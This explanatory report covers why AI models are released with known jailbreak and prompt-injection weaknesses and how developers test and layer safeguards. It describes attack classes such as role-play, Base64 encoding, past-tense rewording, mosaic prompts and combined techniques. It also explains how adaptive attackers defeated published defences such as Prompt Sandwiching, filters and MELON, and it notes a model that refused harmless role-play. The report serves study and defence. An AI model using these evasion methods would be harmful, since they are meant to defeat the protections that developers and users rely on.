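# Why AI systems are released with known adversarial vulnerabilities, and what protects them at launch

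## What a known vulnerability is, and how a model is released

An adversarial vulnerability in an AI system is a weakness that someone can deliberately exploit to make the system do what its developer meant to prevent. The large language models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude all seem to have such weaknesses. Their developers know this when they release them, and often acknowledge it in writing. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks, the prompting techniques that get past a model's protections. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that some jailbreaks of the most reusable kind will likely exist for any model. (A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards.) Two months later, OpenAI used almost the same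 sentence in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model it rated more capable of cyberattacks than any it had released before.

At launch, the two companies claim only that a working attack will take a lot of time and effort to find, and that an attack that gets past one barrier will still face others.

### The terms

A harmless example of a jailbreak involves a cooking assistant on a school website, which its developer has set up to talk about food and never about alcohol, gambling or dating. A pupil asks for a cocktail recipe and the assistant declines. The pupil then asks for a scene from a play in which a bartender explains his best drink, and the assistant gives the recipe.

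A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent misuse. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers safeguards in the model itself and in the system around it. It comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The developer of the cooking assistant could train it to decline questions about alcohol, which would be a safeguard in the model. The developer could also add a classifier, a separate program that scans each answer for the names of spirits before the pupil sees it, as a safeguard in the system. The bartender scene might get the assistant to answer, but the classifier could still flag that answer.

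It matters whether an attack has beaten the model's own training or the safeguards around it, and developers do not always mean the same thing by "jailbreak". Anthropic defines jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, whatever those are. In the robustness tests of the Astra card, OpenAI defines them as prompts that get around the model's refusal training. It runs those tests with the production classifiers switched off, so a prompt can count as a successful jailbreak in OpenAI's results and still fail against the product that people use.

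A jailbreak is universal if one technique works on many prohibited requests without a redesign for each. If the pupil finds that "write it as a play" also gets poker strategy and dating advice out of the cooking assistant, the jailbreak is universal for that assistant. If it works only for cocktails, it is narrow. The thresholds vary here too. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's outside testers first checked whether an attack produced prohibited output on several examples, and OpenAI then tried the promising attacks on longer tasks. Anthropic describes a universal jailbreak as a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. It also has a category below "narrow" for minor jailbreaks, which reach only material that the classifier was blocking as a precaution. A claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who set the threshold and what it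 was.

Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in that the user is the victim and the attacker is a third party. The attacker plants instructions in something the AI system will read, and the system follows them against the user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line of text in their CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter has used the model normally, and the candidate has never accessed the recruiter's system.

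The last distinction is between a class of attack and an instance of it. Asking for forbidden material in the form of fiction is a class, and the bartender scene, in the exact words the pupil typed, is an instance. Kumari, in *Explained*, lists several classes in common use: role-play, disguising a request through translation or odd spelling, moving towards the goal over a series of innocent-looking questions, and filling the conversation with made-up examples of an assistant that complies. Each class has practically endless instances. FAR.AI, a research organisation, used this for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. Its researchers broke existing jailbreaks into building blocks, wrote a program to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand of the resulting prompts against leading models.

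### From image classifiers to chatbots

The problem is older than chatbots. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel it, and that the same altered picture often worked on a second network they had trained separately. Researchers named such pictures adversarial examples and spent the next decade proposing defences, many of which failed as soon as somebody designed an attack specifically for them. Language models could be attacked with ordinary sentences, so people with no mathematics could now write attacks. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and early users of ChatGPT shared a prompt known as DAN, for "Do Anything Now". In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues combined the mathematical and written kinds of attack. Their program searched automatically for strings of characters that, added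 to a harmful request, made openly available chatbots comply, and many of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots whose inner workings the program had no access to. The programmer Willison (2026) was still wondering whether Anthropic had ever successfully dealt with that class of attack.

### Three meanings of "known"

Someone who accuses a company of releasing a model with known vulnerabilities may be referring to any of three situations, which call for different answers. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 describes all three.

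The company may already know of a specific attack that works. Before GPT-5.6 came out, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, attacked its safeguards in several rounds. In every round it found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, often within hours. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), UK AISI had needed six hours to find one for the previous model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI wrote that by launch it had "worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. It was more definite about the findings of four private testing firms, all of which it said it had mitigated before launch. The difference in wording may mean nothing, but whether a company released a model with a known, working attack depends on such details. When the attack method and the date the developer learned of it can be identified, one can ask whether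 the attack still worked on launch day, how much it gave an attacker, and why the developer did not wait.

A company may instead know only that a class of attack works on models like its own. UK AISI told OpenAI to expect more jailbreaks similar to the ones it had reported. Nobody had those prompts yet, but everyone involved had a fair idea of what they would look like. There is plenty of evidence that classes of attack carry over from model to model. According to The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), researchers in Italy got past the safety controls of 31 AI systems by wording their requests as poetry. MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that all of them scored worse under jailbreak attack than in ordinary use, though a lower score does not show how much harm the attacks would allow. A developer that releases its next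 model without trying poetry on it doesn't know of a specific attack that works, but it has every reason to suspect that one exists. It can then be accused of carelessness, and it can answer by showing which known classes of attack it tried, in how many variations, and with what result.

In the weakest sense, a "known" vulnerability is just the general expectation that some attack exists. UK AISI reports successful jailbreaks against every model it has tested, and OpenAI calls jailbreaks "an endemic issue for AI models". In this sense, every company releases every model with known vulnerabilities, so the accusation does not distinguish careful developers from reckless ones. It becomes an argument against releasing models above a certain level of capability, or at least against giving the public their full capability. That argument is serious, but a developer cannot answer it by fixing vulnerabilities.

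The confusion also helps developers. They can truthfully say that no model is perfectly robust, but that doesn't explain why a particular attack reported weeks before launch still worked afterwards.

### The steps of a release

What a developer knows about a model's vulnerabilities depends on how far it has got in a release process that takes months. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a useful example because the company documented it in unusual detail.

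The developer first trains the model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers until it predicts text well. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to teach it to reason through problems. Training produces both the capabilities that make the model useful and those that make it dangerous, and they are largely the same.

Safety training teaches the model to refuse certain requests. For Astra, this included training the model to resist attempted jailbreaks (adversarial training). OpenAI keeps the safety training for biology separate from the training of its classifiers, hoping that an attack that works on one will not automatically work on the other. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the previous generation. OpenAI published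 these results two days before the release, and relied on the other layers to catch the roughly one request in twelve that the model did not refuse.

Capability tests help determine how strong those layers of protection must be. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only the goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from published flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, the model found and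 used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. Before reaching that conclusion, OpenAI had scaled up testing of its safeguards and paused internal work on Astra wherever that work did not meet stricter security rules.

Red-teaming, in which people and programs attack the model on the developer's behalf, overlaps with most of this. So does tuning the safeguards, which mostly means deciding how readily a classifier should flag a request. Anthropic trains the cyber classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 to distinguish four categories of request, from clearly dangerous to clearly benign. It then sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, which causes false refusals but lets fewer harmful requests through. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to create more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run, particularly for people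 whose job is to defend computer systems.

The developer then decides whether to release the model. On 1 September OpenAI announced that it believed Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". OpenAI made that judgement itself, under a framework it had written, and by saying "sufficiently" it conceded that some risk remains.

OpenAI released Astra in stages. On 3 September, it launched Astra with the full set of production safeguards and limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It planned to follow this with Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. A staged release gives the riskiest capabilities first to people the developer has checked, so the developer has time to see what goes wrong before more people get access.

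Developers continue to monitor use and adjust safeguards after general release. OpenAI's automated systems look for suspicious account behavior, and the company can restrict or ban those accounts. A rapid-response team investigates reports of new jailbreaks. Developers can also loosen safeguards. After Fable 5's launch, Anthropic worked on its biology classifiers to let more legitimate research through, but continued to send requests in areas such as virology and toxicology to a different model.

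In practice, the steps above overlap. The private firms that tested GPT-5.6 got access on 3 June, and OpenAI fixed problems as the reports arrived and published the system card on 9 July. UK AISI also tests OpenAI's biological safeguards, in what OpenAI describes as an ongoing collaboration rather than one tied to a single launch. People find attacks both before and after release, so the vulnerabilities a developer knows about at launch are a snapshot of a list that changes every week.

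### Why a software bug is a different thing

Ordinary software also ships with known bugs. Companies keep lists of them, rank them by severity, fix the worst before release and leave the rest for later. Anthropic makes the same comparison in a footnote, saying that no software is immune to vulnerabilities, but that these are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks.

Much of the system for handling software flaws carries over to AI models. Security specialists rate software flaws on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, and the Frontier Model Forum has published a first version of a similar scale for jailbreaks that affect cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the new scale grades a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four points: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how wide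 a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The first point counts most. Reporting is less developed for jailbreaks than for software flaws. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to the developer, whereas established disclosure practices in cybersecurity provide one.

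Vulnerabilities in ordinary software and in AI models differ in how they can be repaired. SQL injection, an old attack on websites, is possible when a programmer builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. A malicious visitor can type a piece of a command, and the database carries it out. The programmer can fix this by finding the faulty line and rewriting it to send the command and the visitor's text separately. The database then never treats the text as a command, so no rewording of the attack will work there again.

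A language model has no such line between instructions and other text. As David C explains, it receives the developer's instructions and everybody else's text as one stream, and predicts the next piece of text from all of it. Developers can mark some passages as data or train the model to give them less weight, but in his view they are adding a distinction that the technology itself does not have. Refusals are not kept in a separate part of the model either. Whatever makes the cooking assistant decline to discuss cocktails and then relent for a bartender is somewhere in the numbers that training adjusted, mixed up with whatever makes it good at writing plays. The developer can train the model further or add a classifier, but either may change how the system treats other requests. When Anthropic trained a classifier to block one reported jailbreak of Fable 5, the classifier also began to flag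 more harmless coding requests.

Unlike software vendors of the past, developers of hosted models can change a classifier for every user at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update. Even when a clean fix exists, people may not apply it. SQL injection was public knowledge in the 1990s, but by David C's account the attacks peaked only around 2010, after most websites that depended on databases had launched without protection. He fears a repeat with prompt injection, which has no clean fix. He advises organisations to limit what a model can do when an injection succeeds, and to consider leaving language models out of any system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

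## Why blocking one attack does not close the class

When a developer fixes a reported jailbreak, the fix usually blocks the reported prompt and some close variants, but the rest of the class still works. This is partly because of how developers train models to refuse, and partly because a defender must choose a defence before the attacker chooses an attack. Some researchers have also offered proofs that no fix can be complete, but these proofs are narrower than their titles suggest.

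### What refusal training leaves open

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) named two ways safety training can fail: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Researchers still use both terms.

Objectives compete because a developer trains a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a request that makes these aims conflict. One family of attacks tells the model to open its answer with an enthusiastic phrase of agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and in the text it learned from, people who agree enthusiastically seldom refuse in the next sentence. To check that the attack depended on the phrase's wording, Wei and colleagues replaced it with "Hello!". On GPT-4, the success rate over 32 harmful requests fell from 22% to 6%.

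*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that refusal training mainly changes the first few words of an answer, which would explain why an opening phrase matters so much. If anything gets the model past those words without a refusal, it continues much as it would have without safety training. Such a model can do well in tests before release because it refuses under ordinary questioning.

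Mismatched generalisation occurs because a model learns its general abilities from an enormous range of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It can therefore understand some inputs that it has never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 could read harmful requests in Base64 and complied with 34% of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand the encoding. More capable models are more exposed to this problem unless the developer extends refusal training as fast as their abilities grow.

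A gap in refusal training can be as simple as a change of tense. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) found that refusal training carried over well from one language to another but poorly from the present tense to the past. The suggested explanation is that a model represents the same idea in nearly the same way across languages but has to represent the tenses differently. Training on past-tense examples closed the gap, but a developer can add those examples only after someone has thought to try the past tense.

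An attacker can also use only requests that the model will answer. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls these mosaic prompts. For example, ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, consists of functions that are individually ordinary. A user could ask for each function in a separate conversation and then combine them. The user has to know how the pieces fit, although the model might explain that too. No single answer breaks a rule, so more training on single answers does not help. Spreading a request over many turns of one conversation exploits the same weakness, but a safeguard that reads the whole conversation has some chance of detecting it.

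Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed. The model even refused a harmless request phrased as role-play. But for each of the 32 harmful requests they tested, at least one of their other attacks worked.

Attackers can also combine techniques. Asking for an agreeable opening, forbidding the usual words of refusal and encoding the request in Base64 each worked on 22% to 34% of requests to GPT-4. Combining all three with a few others worked on 94%. Ten techniques can make over a thousand combinations, even if their order doesn't matter, and training against each technique separately covers only ten of them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time may succeed when combined.

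These percentages are for 2023 models, and the 91.5% refusal rate that OpenAI reported for Astra suggests that training has improved since. Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanation only indirectly, because the companies kept their training details private. The explanation has lasted because it does not depend on a particular model.

### The defender moves first

After a developer tests and releases a defence, attackers can study it and revise their attacks after each attempt. Security researchers call an attack made to fit a particular defence an adaptive attack. Testing a defence against last year's jailbreaks shows only whether it stops those jailbreaks. Cryptographers have long assumed that the attacker knows the system's design and has a lot of computing power.

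In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied that standard to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The defences' developers had mostly tested them on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attack programs given little computing power, and most had reported attack success rates close to zero.

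The team used four kinds of attacker, all of which propose an attack, score the result, keep the best attempts and revise them. One used calculations from inside the model to guide its revisions, as in the attacks on image classifiers. Another was a language model that learned through reinforcement learning which of its attempts worked. A third had a language model repeatedly rewrite the most promising attacks. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. The automated attackers achieved the following results.

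| How the defence works | Defence | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions that mark or repeat the trusted text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Extra instructions that a program has optimised to prevent harm | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Further training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
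| A separate filter that looks for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| A hidden test that the attacker should not know about | Data Sentinel | every case tested |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Against fixed attacks, MetaSecAlign had let through 2%, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1%.

The attackers got past Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's task to keep the model on it, by presenting their own task as a step the model had to complete before it could finish the user's. The filters missed attacks written like routine office notices, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many real notices. MELON runs the model a second time on a dummy task and compares the two runs, so the attack program learned to write instructions that took effect only in the real run.

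On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A defence that survives an automated adaptive attack has therefore passed a harder test than a fixed list of attacks, but it may still fail against human attackers.

It is less clear how far these results extend beyond the 12 defences. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, but did not try to measure the resources this took. Their search program received the filters' confidence scores, which an ordinary customer would not normally see. Most of the defences were academic proposals or small filters, and the team mainly attacked them one at a time, though they report that combining several filters did not stop the attacks either. The study is strong evidence that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed test means very little. It doesn't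 show that nine attacks in ten would get through the layers around a commercial model, and the researchers consider filters worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

### Which defences have held up since

Several defences from 2026 have been tested against adaptive attacks, with mixed results. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) ran a multi-turn adaptive attack that succeeded 50% of the time against an undefended system and still succeeded 39.9% and 35.2% of the time against two systems with fixed defences. It proposes a defence that revises its rules after each attack it sees, so that the attacker would at least no longer be the only side that improves.

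Defences that monitor a model's internal activity have a poor record under this kind of test. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler reached a 100% success rate against both published Circuit Breakers models with only three changes to an attack the inventors had used in their own evaluation.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports better results with a method that adjusts a small part of the mechanism a model uses to weigh words against each other. On one model, it rejected about 97% of attempts by a program that optimised its attacks directly against the method. The method's developers ran these tests themselves, using two automated attackers, so by the standard of Nasr and colleagues it has not yet been tested against the strongest attacks. On another model, the version that rejected over 99% of non-adaptive attacks also refused 13% of harmless requests that looked suspicious.

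The defences that held completely also did not depend on the model to resist attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker to test nine ways of protecting secrets held by a model, with more than 20,000 attacks in all. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user received it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. In *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026), adaptive attackers reduced the success rate of a text-based defence from 94% to 87%. A separate boundary, which prevents text from an untrusted source from authorising any action, held every time. That boundary came with a mathematical proof, and the attacks, which covered only 30 scenarios, were an attempt to find a hole in it.

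Both checks that held enforce a rule that a programmer can state exactly: a secret must not leave, or untrusted text must not authorise an action. Nobody can write such a rule for "does not help anyone build a weapon". Exact rules may not be enough either. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposed a tougher test for defences that sit outside the model, because nobody yet knew whether their near-zero failure rates would hold up under a strong, optimised attack.

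### When the honest request and the harmful one are the same

The attacks described so far all disguise something, but in some fields an attacker doesn't need to. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can ask the same question about a toxin in the same words. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) starts from the point that whether an answer does harm can depend on who is asking, and a safeguard that reads only the text does not have that information.

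Suppose 10,000 people send an identical question and one of them means harm. A filter that uses only the text must either allow all 10,000 requests or refuse them all. A better classifier or more training examples wouldn't change this, because the text doesn't show which sender means harm. Users could explain why they are asking, but the person who means harm could lie, for example by claiming to be a vaccine researcher.

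*BioTIER* (2026) describes two policies that developers of biology safeguards tend to adopt. Some refuse requests across broad areas of biology, which blocks useful science, while others answer freely and leave material available that would help someone misuse biology. Developers are choosing which error to accept, and those who choose the permissive policy release a model with a weakness that people can exploit without a jailbreak.

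This limit is absolute, but it applies only where honest people send the same words as attackers. Few honest people ask for complete instructions for a weapon, so refusing those requests blocks little legitimate use. A developer can also check who is sending a request. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* proposes identity checks, proof of affiliation with an institution and government certificates, which are harder to fake than a sentence about one's job. OpenAI applies the same reasoning in its plan to open Astra's advanced cyber abilities first to testers and defenders it has vetted.

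### What the impossibility proofs prove

Anthropic's statement that full robustness is "probably impossible" might rest on mathematical proof, a long run of failures, or both. Such proofs exist, but each applies only to a particular kind of defence.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, deal with training. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, with weight α, and a well-behaved part:

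P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Safety training makes α small. A prompt then shifts the balance, because the model adjusts its expectations to the text in front of it. Each sentence that the badly behaved part would be more likely to write counts as evidence that this part is the one speaking. If every such sentence multiplies the odds by about e^β, where β measures how different the two parts are, the badly behaved part draws level after roughly

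n ≈ ln((1 − α)/α) / β

sentences. With α at one in a million and β at 1, figures chosen only for illustration, that comes to 14 sentences. If the developer makes the model a thousand times better behaved, the attacker needs 21.

The result explains why training that only reduces a behaviour gives little protection against someone determined to bring it out. Wolf and colleagues extend it to conversations in which each message has a limited length. But the proof requires that α is above zero, that the two parts stay distinguishable as the text goes on and that the prompt can be as long as necessary. It also doesn't account for a separate safeguard that might detect 14 sentences of villainous text and end the conversation.

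Glukhov and colleagues argue that a user can get around a filter on a model's output by asking the model to put its answer into a code that only the user can undo. Any harmless-looking string could then be a harmful one in disguise, so a filter that must treat coded versions of harmful text as harmful has to permit everything or nothing. This assumes that the model can carry out whatever coding the user asks for, and they concede that models often make mistakes, though fewer with access to a code interpreter. It also assumes that the filter does not have access to the request. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a switch to a classifier that reads the question and answer together, after attackers had got the model to refer to chemicals as food flavourings.

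In the same paper, Glukhov and colleagues make a broader argument from Rice's theorem. No procedure can decide for every possible program whether it behaves in a given way, so none can reliably identify the harmful ones. They acknowledge that the theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory. The same theoretical limit applies to virus scanners, which people still find useful.

The most recent proof, in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), concerns filters that use less computation than the model they guard. It relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic device that is quick to make but cannot be opened without a fixed amount of computation. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle. The model does enough computation to open it, but the filter, which has to be much faster, cannot distinguish the puzzle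 from an innocent prompt. Wei and colleagues had already argued informally that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model.

Ball and colleagues prove that models exist for which no fast prompt filter works. They don't prove this for the models companies sell, and they admit that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. But they point out that weaknesses that looked contrived have led to real thefts, including one in 2016 of over $60 million from users of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The proof also covers only filters that can't see the model's internals. Anthropic's newer system includes a detector that reads the model's internal activity and needs little compute. Anthropic says this activity is much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's answers. *Revisiting JBShield* summarises work in which Bailey and colleagues manipulated such activity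 by searching for inputs that produced harmful answers while the activity looked innocent. Their method requires the model's weights, the numbers that define it, which customers of a hosted model don't have. Anthropic's claim may therefore hold for hosted models but not for models anyone can download.

The claim that the problem "cannot be fixed" is therefore justified in three specific senses. A filter cannot tell identical requests apart, training that leaves a trace of a behaviour cannot be relied on to keep users from eliciting it, and an outside filter that uses little compute cannot be guaranteed to work for every model. None of the proofs covers a whole product, which combines a trained model, filters that see the conversation and the model's internals, checks on who the user is, and staff who close accounts.

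For the whole product, the pessimistic case rests on experience. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) see little hope of solving the problem for language models, because a decade of work on adversarial examples for image classifiers, a much simpler problem, was largely unsuccessful. Attackers of image classifiers could change each pixel only slightly, and everyone agreed on what counted as a mistake. With language models, attackers can type anything, and "harmful" has no formal definition.

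This is a good argument for expecting more failures, but it shows only that the problem has not been fixed. Research on image models had one partial success. Generating the strongest possible attacks during training, instead of reusing old ones, made models robust to the kinds of attack used. Rando and colleagues also discuss the view that jailbreaks could be easier to prevent than image attacks, since a model need only never produce certain content, whatever the context. They doubt this because an attacker can break a harmful request into harmless questions. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but argue that the worst case has barely improved.

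### The rising cost of an attack

Even if a defence always fails eventually, it can still take attackers more time and effort to break. Anthropic's figures are the clearest evidence that this is happening. Anthropic reports that testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on its newer classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal only if it gets the system to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would, so an attack that managed seven would not have counted. Anthropic was also testing its own product. UK AISI's six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 comes from different testers working on a different system with a different target, so the two figures don't show a trend.

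An attack may take time and also make the model's answers worse. Some of the disguises that got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers lowered the model's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to as low as 32%. The loss varied a lot between attacks, and Anthropic expects attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

Attacks can also suddenly become easier when someone automates the work. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) built a program whose only feedback from each attempt is whether the classifier flagged it. The program sets a series of intermediate targets and concentrates on cases close to the classifier's dividing line, where a small improvement in the attack changes the verdict. They believe it is the first fully automated method to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers.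 It also beat the classifier that screens requests to GPT-5. These results don't establish whether Anthropic's newer version of Constitutional Classifiers would withstand it.

Nasr and colleagues would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could defeat it in a day. A developer deciding on a release may reasonably set a lower standard, since most people who want to misuse a chatbot lack both the processors and the skill. But that standard has to account for the fact that one skilled person can publish a working attack for others to copy. An attack that learns from a classifier's outputs has to trigger the classifier repeatedly, so a developer who monitors accounts as well as individual messages has a chance to stop it before it finishes.

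## How models are attacked before release, and what the tests can show

If a developer claims that attacking its model takes a lot of effort or money, it has to measure how much, and the only known way is to attack the model. Tests before a release differ in who attacks, how much of the system the attackers can see and how long they have. Successful attacks are easy to interpret, but most of the results that developers publish at launch are failed attacks, which are much harder.

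### Fixed lists of attacks

The simplest test sends the model a fixed list of known attacks and counts the refusals. It is cheap to run and uses the same prompts for every model. OpenAI built such a list for Astra, covering biology, violence and cybersecurity, with prompts from attack programs it had instructed to get past earlier GPT models. Astra refused 98.2% of the prompts about severe biological risks, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3%.

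Part of that gap arises because the test used prompts that older models had already failed on. OpenAI acknowledges that it expected low scores from those models, and that the scores don't represent how they handle real traffic. To check whether Astra had merely learned to recognise the tricks used in its training, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attack program that had contributed nothing to the training data. OpenAI later added a comparison of five models, but each score combines the two halves, so readers can't tell whether Astra did worse against the unfamiliar program.

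OpenAI gives a margin of error with each score. Astra's 91.5% on cyber prompts has a 95% confidence interval from 88.4% to 94.4%, which is about what 350 prompts would produce. The interval accounts for chance in which prompts of this kind were chosen, but not for kinds of attack that nobody thought to include.

Developers also run regression tests, replaying old jailbreaks to check that a new model still resists them. For Astra, OpenAI found no material regressions, and none of the old cyber jailbreaks it replayed led to a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. This testing matters because a newer model can be less resistant to jailbreaks than an older one. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), in the first tests the two GPT-6.2 models released in November resisted attempts to get round their rules less well than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then adjusted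 the point at which the models refuse.

Developers retire a list of test prompts once every new model passes it, because the results no longer show which model is better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how the company replaced a benchmark based on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, with attackers that hold a conversation. By Astra's launch, OpenAI had also dropped two of its older prompt-injection tests. A published list may become outdated faster because its prompts can end up in training data. Gray Swan, a firm that attacks AI models to test them, keeps its prompts private for this reason, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

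A model can also do well on a list of attacks by refusing nearly everything. OpenAI suspects that some of the high robustness scores of GPT-6 Luna, its smallest GPT-6 model, reflect a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too. Testers can detect this by including harmless questions alongside the harmful ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both, combining four public tests with a new one that applies common jailbreak techniques.

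### Programs that attack

An automated attacker reads the model's answer and tries again. OpenAI ran such attackers against Astra over many turns of conversation, choosing ones very different from those it had used in training. It gave each attacker n attempts and counted the model as successful only if it withstood all n. This is much stricter than averaging the results of the attempts, and it better matches the attacker's aim, since someone who wants one dangerous answer doesn't care how many refusals come first.

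OpenAI used its own attack program, GPT-Red, both to train Astra against prompt injection and to test it. Astra resisted 99.79% of the injections hidden in outside material, up from 96.23% for the previous model. This is good evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red, but weaker evidence that Astra would resist attackers whose methods differ from those it was trained on.

The largest effort was a search for universal jailbreaks against the whole system, including its safeguards. OpenAI replayed old attacks, generated systematic variations on them and searched for new methods. One measured part of this work used about 200,000 GPU-hours, or almost 23 years on a single chip, counting only the computing done by the model under attack. The attackers could read Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot see. They found new jailbreaks that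 got Astra to help build exploits, and OpenAI put mitigations in place.

OpenAI reports how many GPU-hours it spent searching for jailbreaks, which measures its effort, but not when in the search it found them. The timing would make the total more informative. If the attackers found everything in the first tenth of the search and nothing afterwards, the remaining jailbreaks are probably rare or very different from the ones found. If they were still finding new ones at the end, 200,000 hours was too few.

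Anthropic also attacks its models with programs that learn. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* describes campaigns of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, in which the attacker improved through reinforcement learning. Anthropic reported the success rate over repeated attempts. It tested its later model Claude Sonnet 5 against prompt injection by adaptive attackers in several settings, including coding.

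### In-house teams, contractors and bounty hunters

People still find attacks that programs miss, as the human competitors did against the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. The developer's own staff have the best access and the most time. They also know how the safeguards are supposed to work, which helps them find known kinds of weakness but may keep them from thinking like someone without that knowledge.

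Developers therefore bring in outside firms. Four private organisations attacked Astra's safeguards for OpenAI, using both human testers and automated methods. They had grey-box access, which is more than a customer gets but less than an employee has. When the system blocked an attack, an interface showed the testers which stage had blocked it, so they could work on one barrier at a time. OpenAI asked them for the full record of each attack so that its engineers could reproduce it and fix the weakness.

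None of the four firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI assessed how much prohibited behaviour an attack unlocked and, if it unlocked any, how much worse the model became at the task. The second criterion matters because a jailbreak that leaves the model unable to write working code is of little use to a criminal. For cyber attacks, OpenAI screened candidate jailbreaks on part of ExploitBench and ran the promising ones on the full benchmark. The firms therefore found no severe jailbreak, though they may have found minor ones.

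OpenAI has worked with these firms over several launches and argues that they get better at attacking as they learn its policies and systems. That seems right, but OpenAI is also choosing its own testers, and their shared history may give them the same blind spots.

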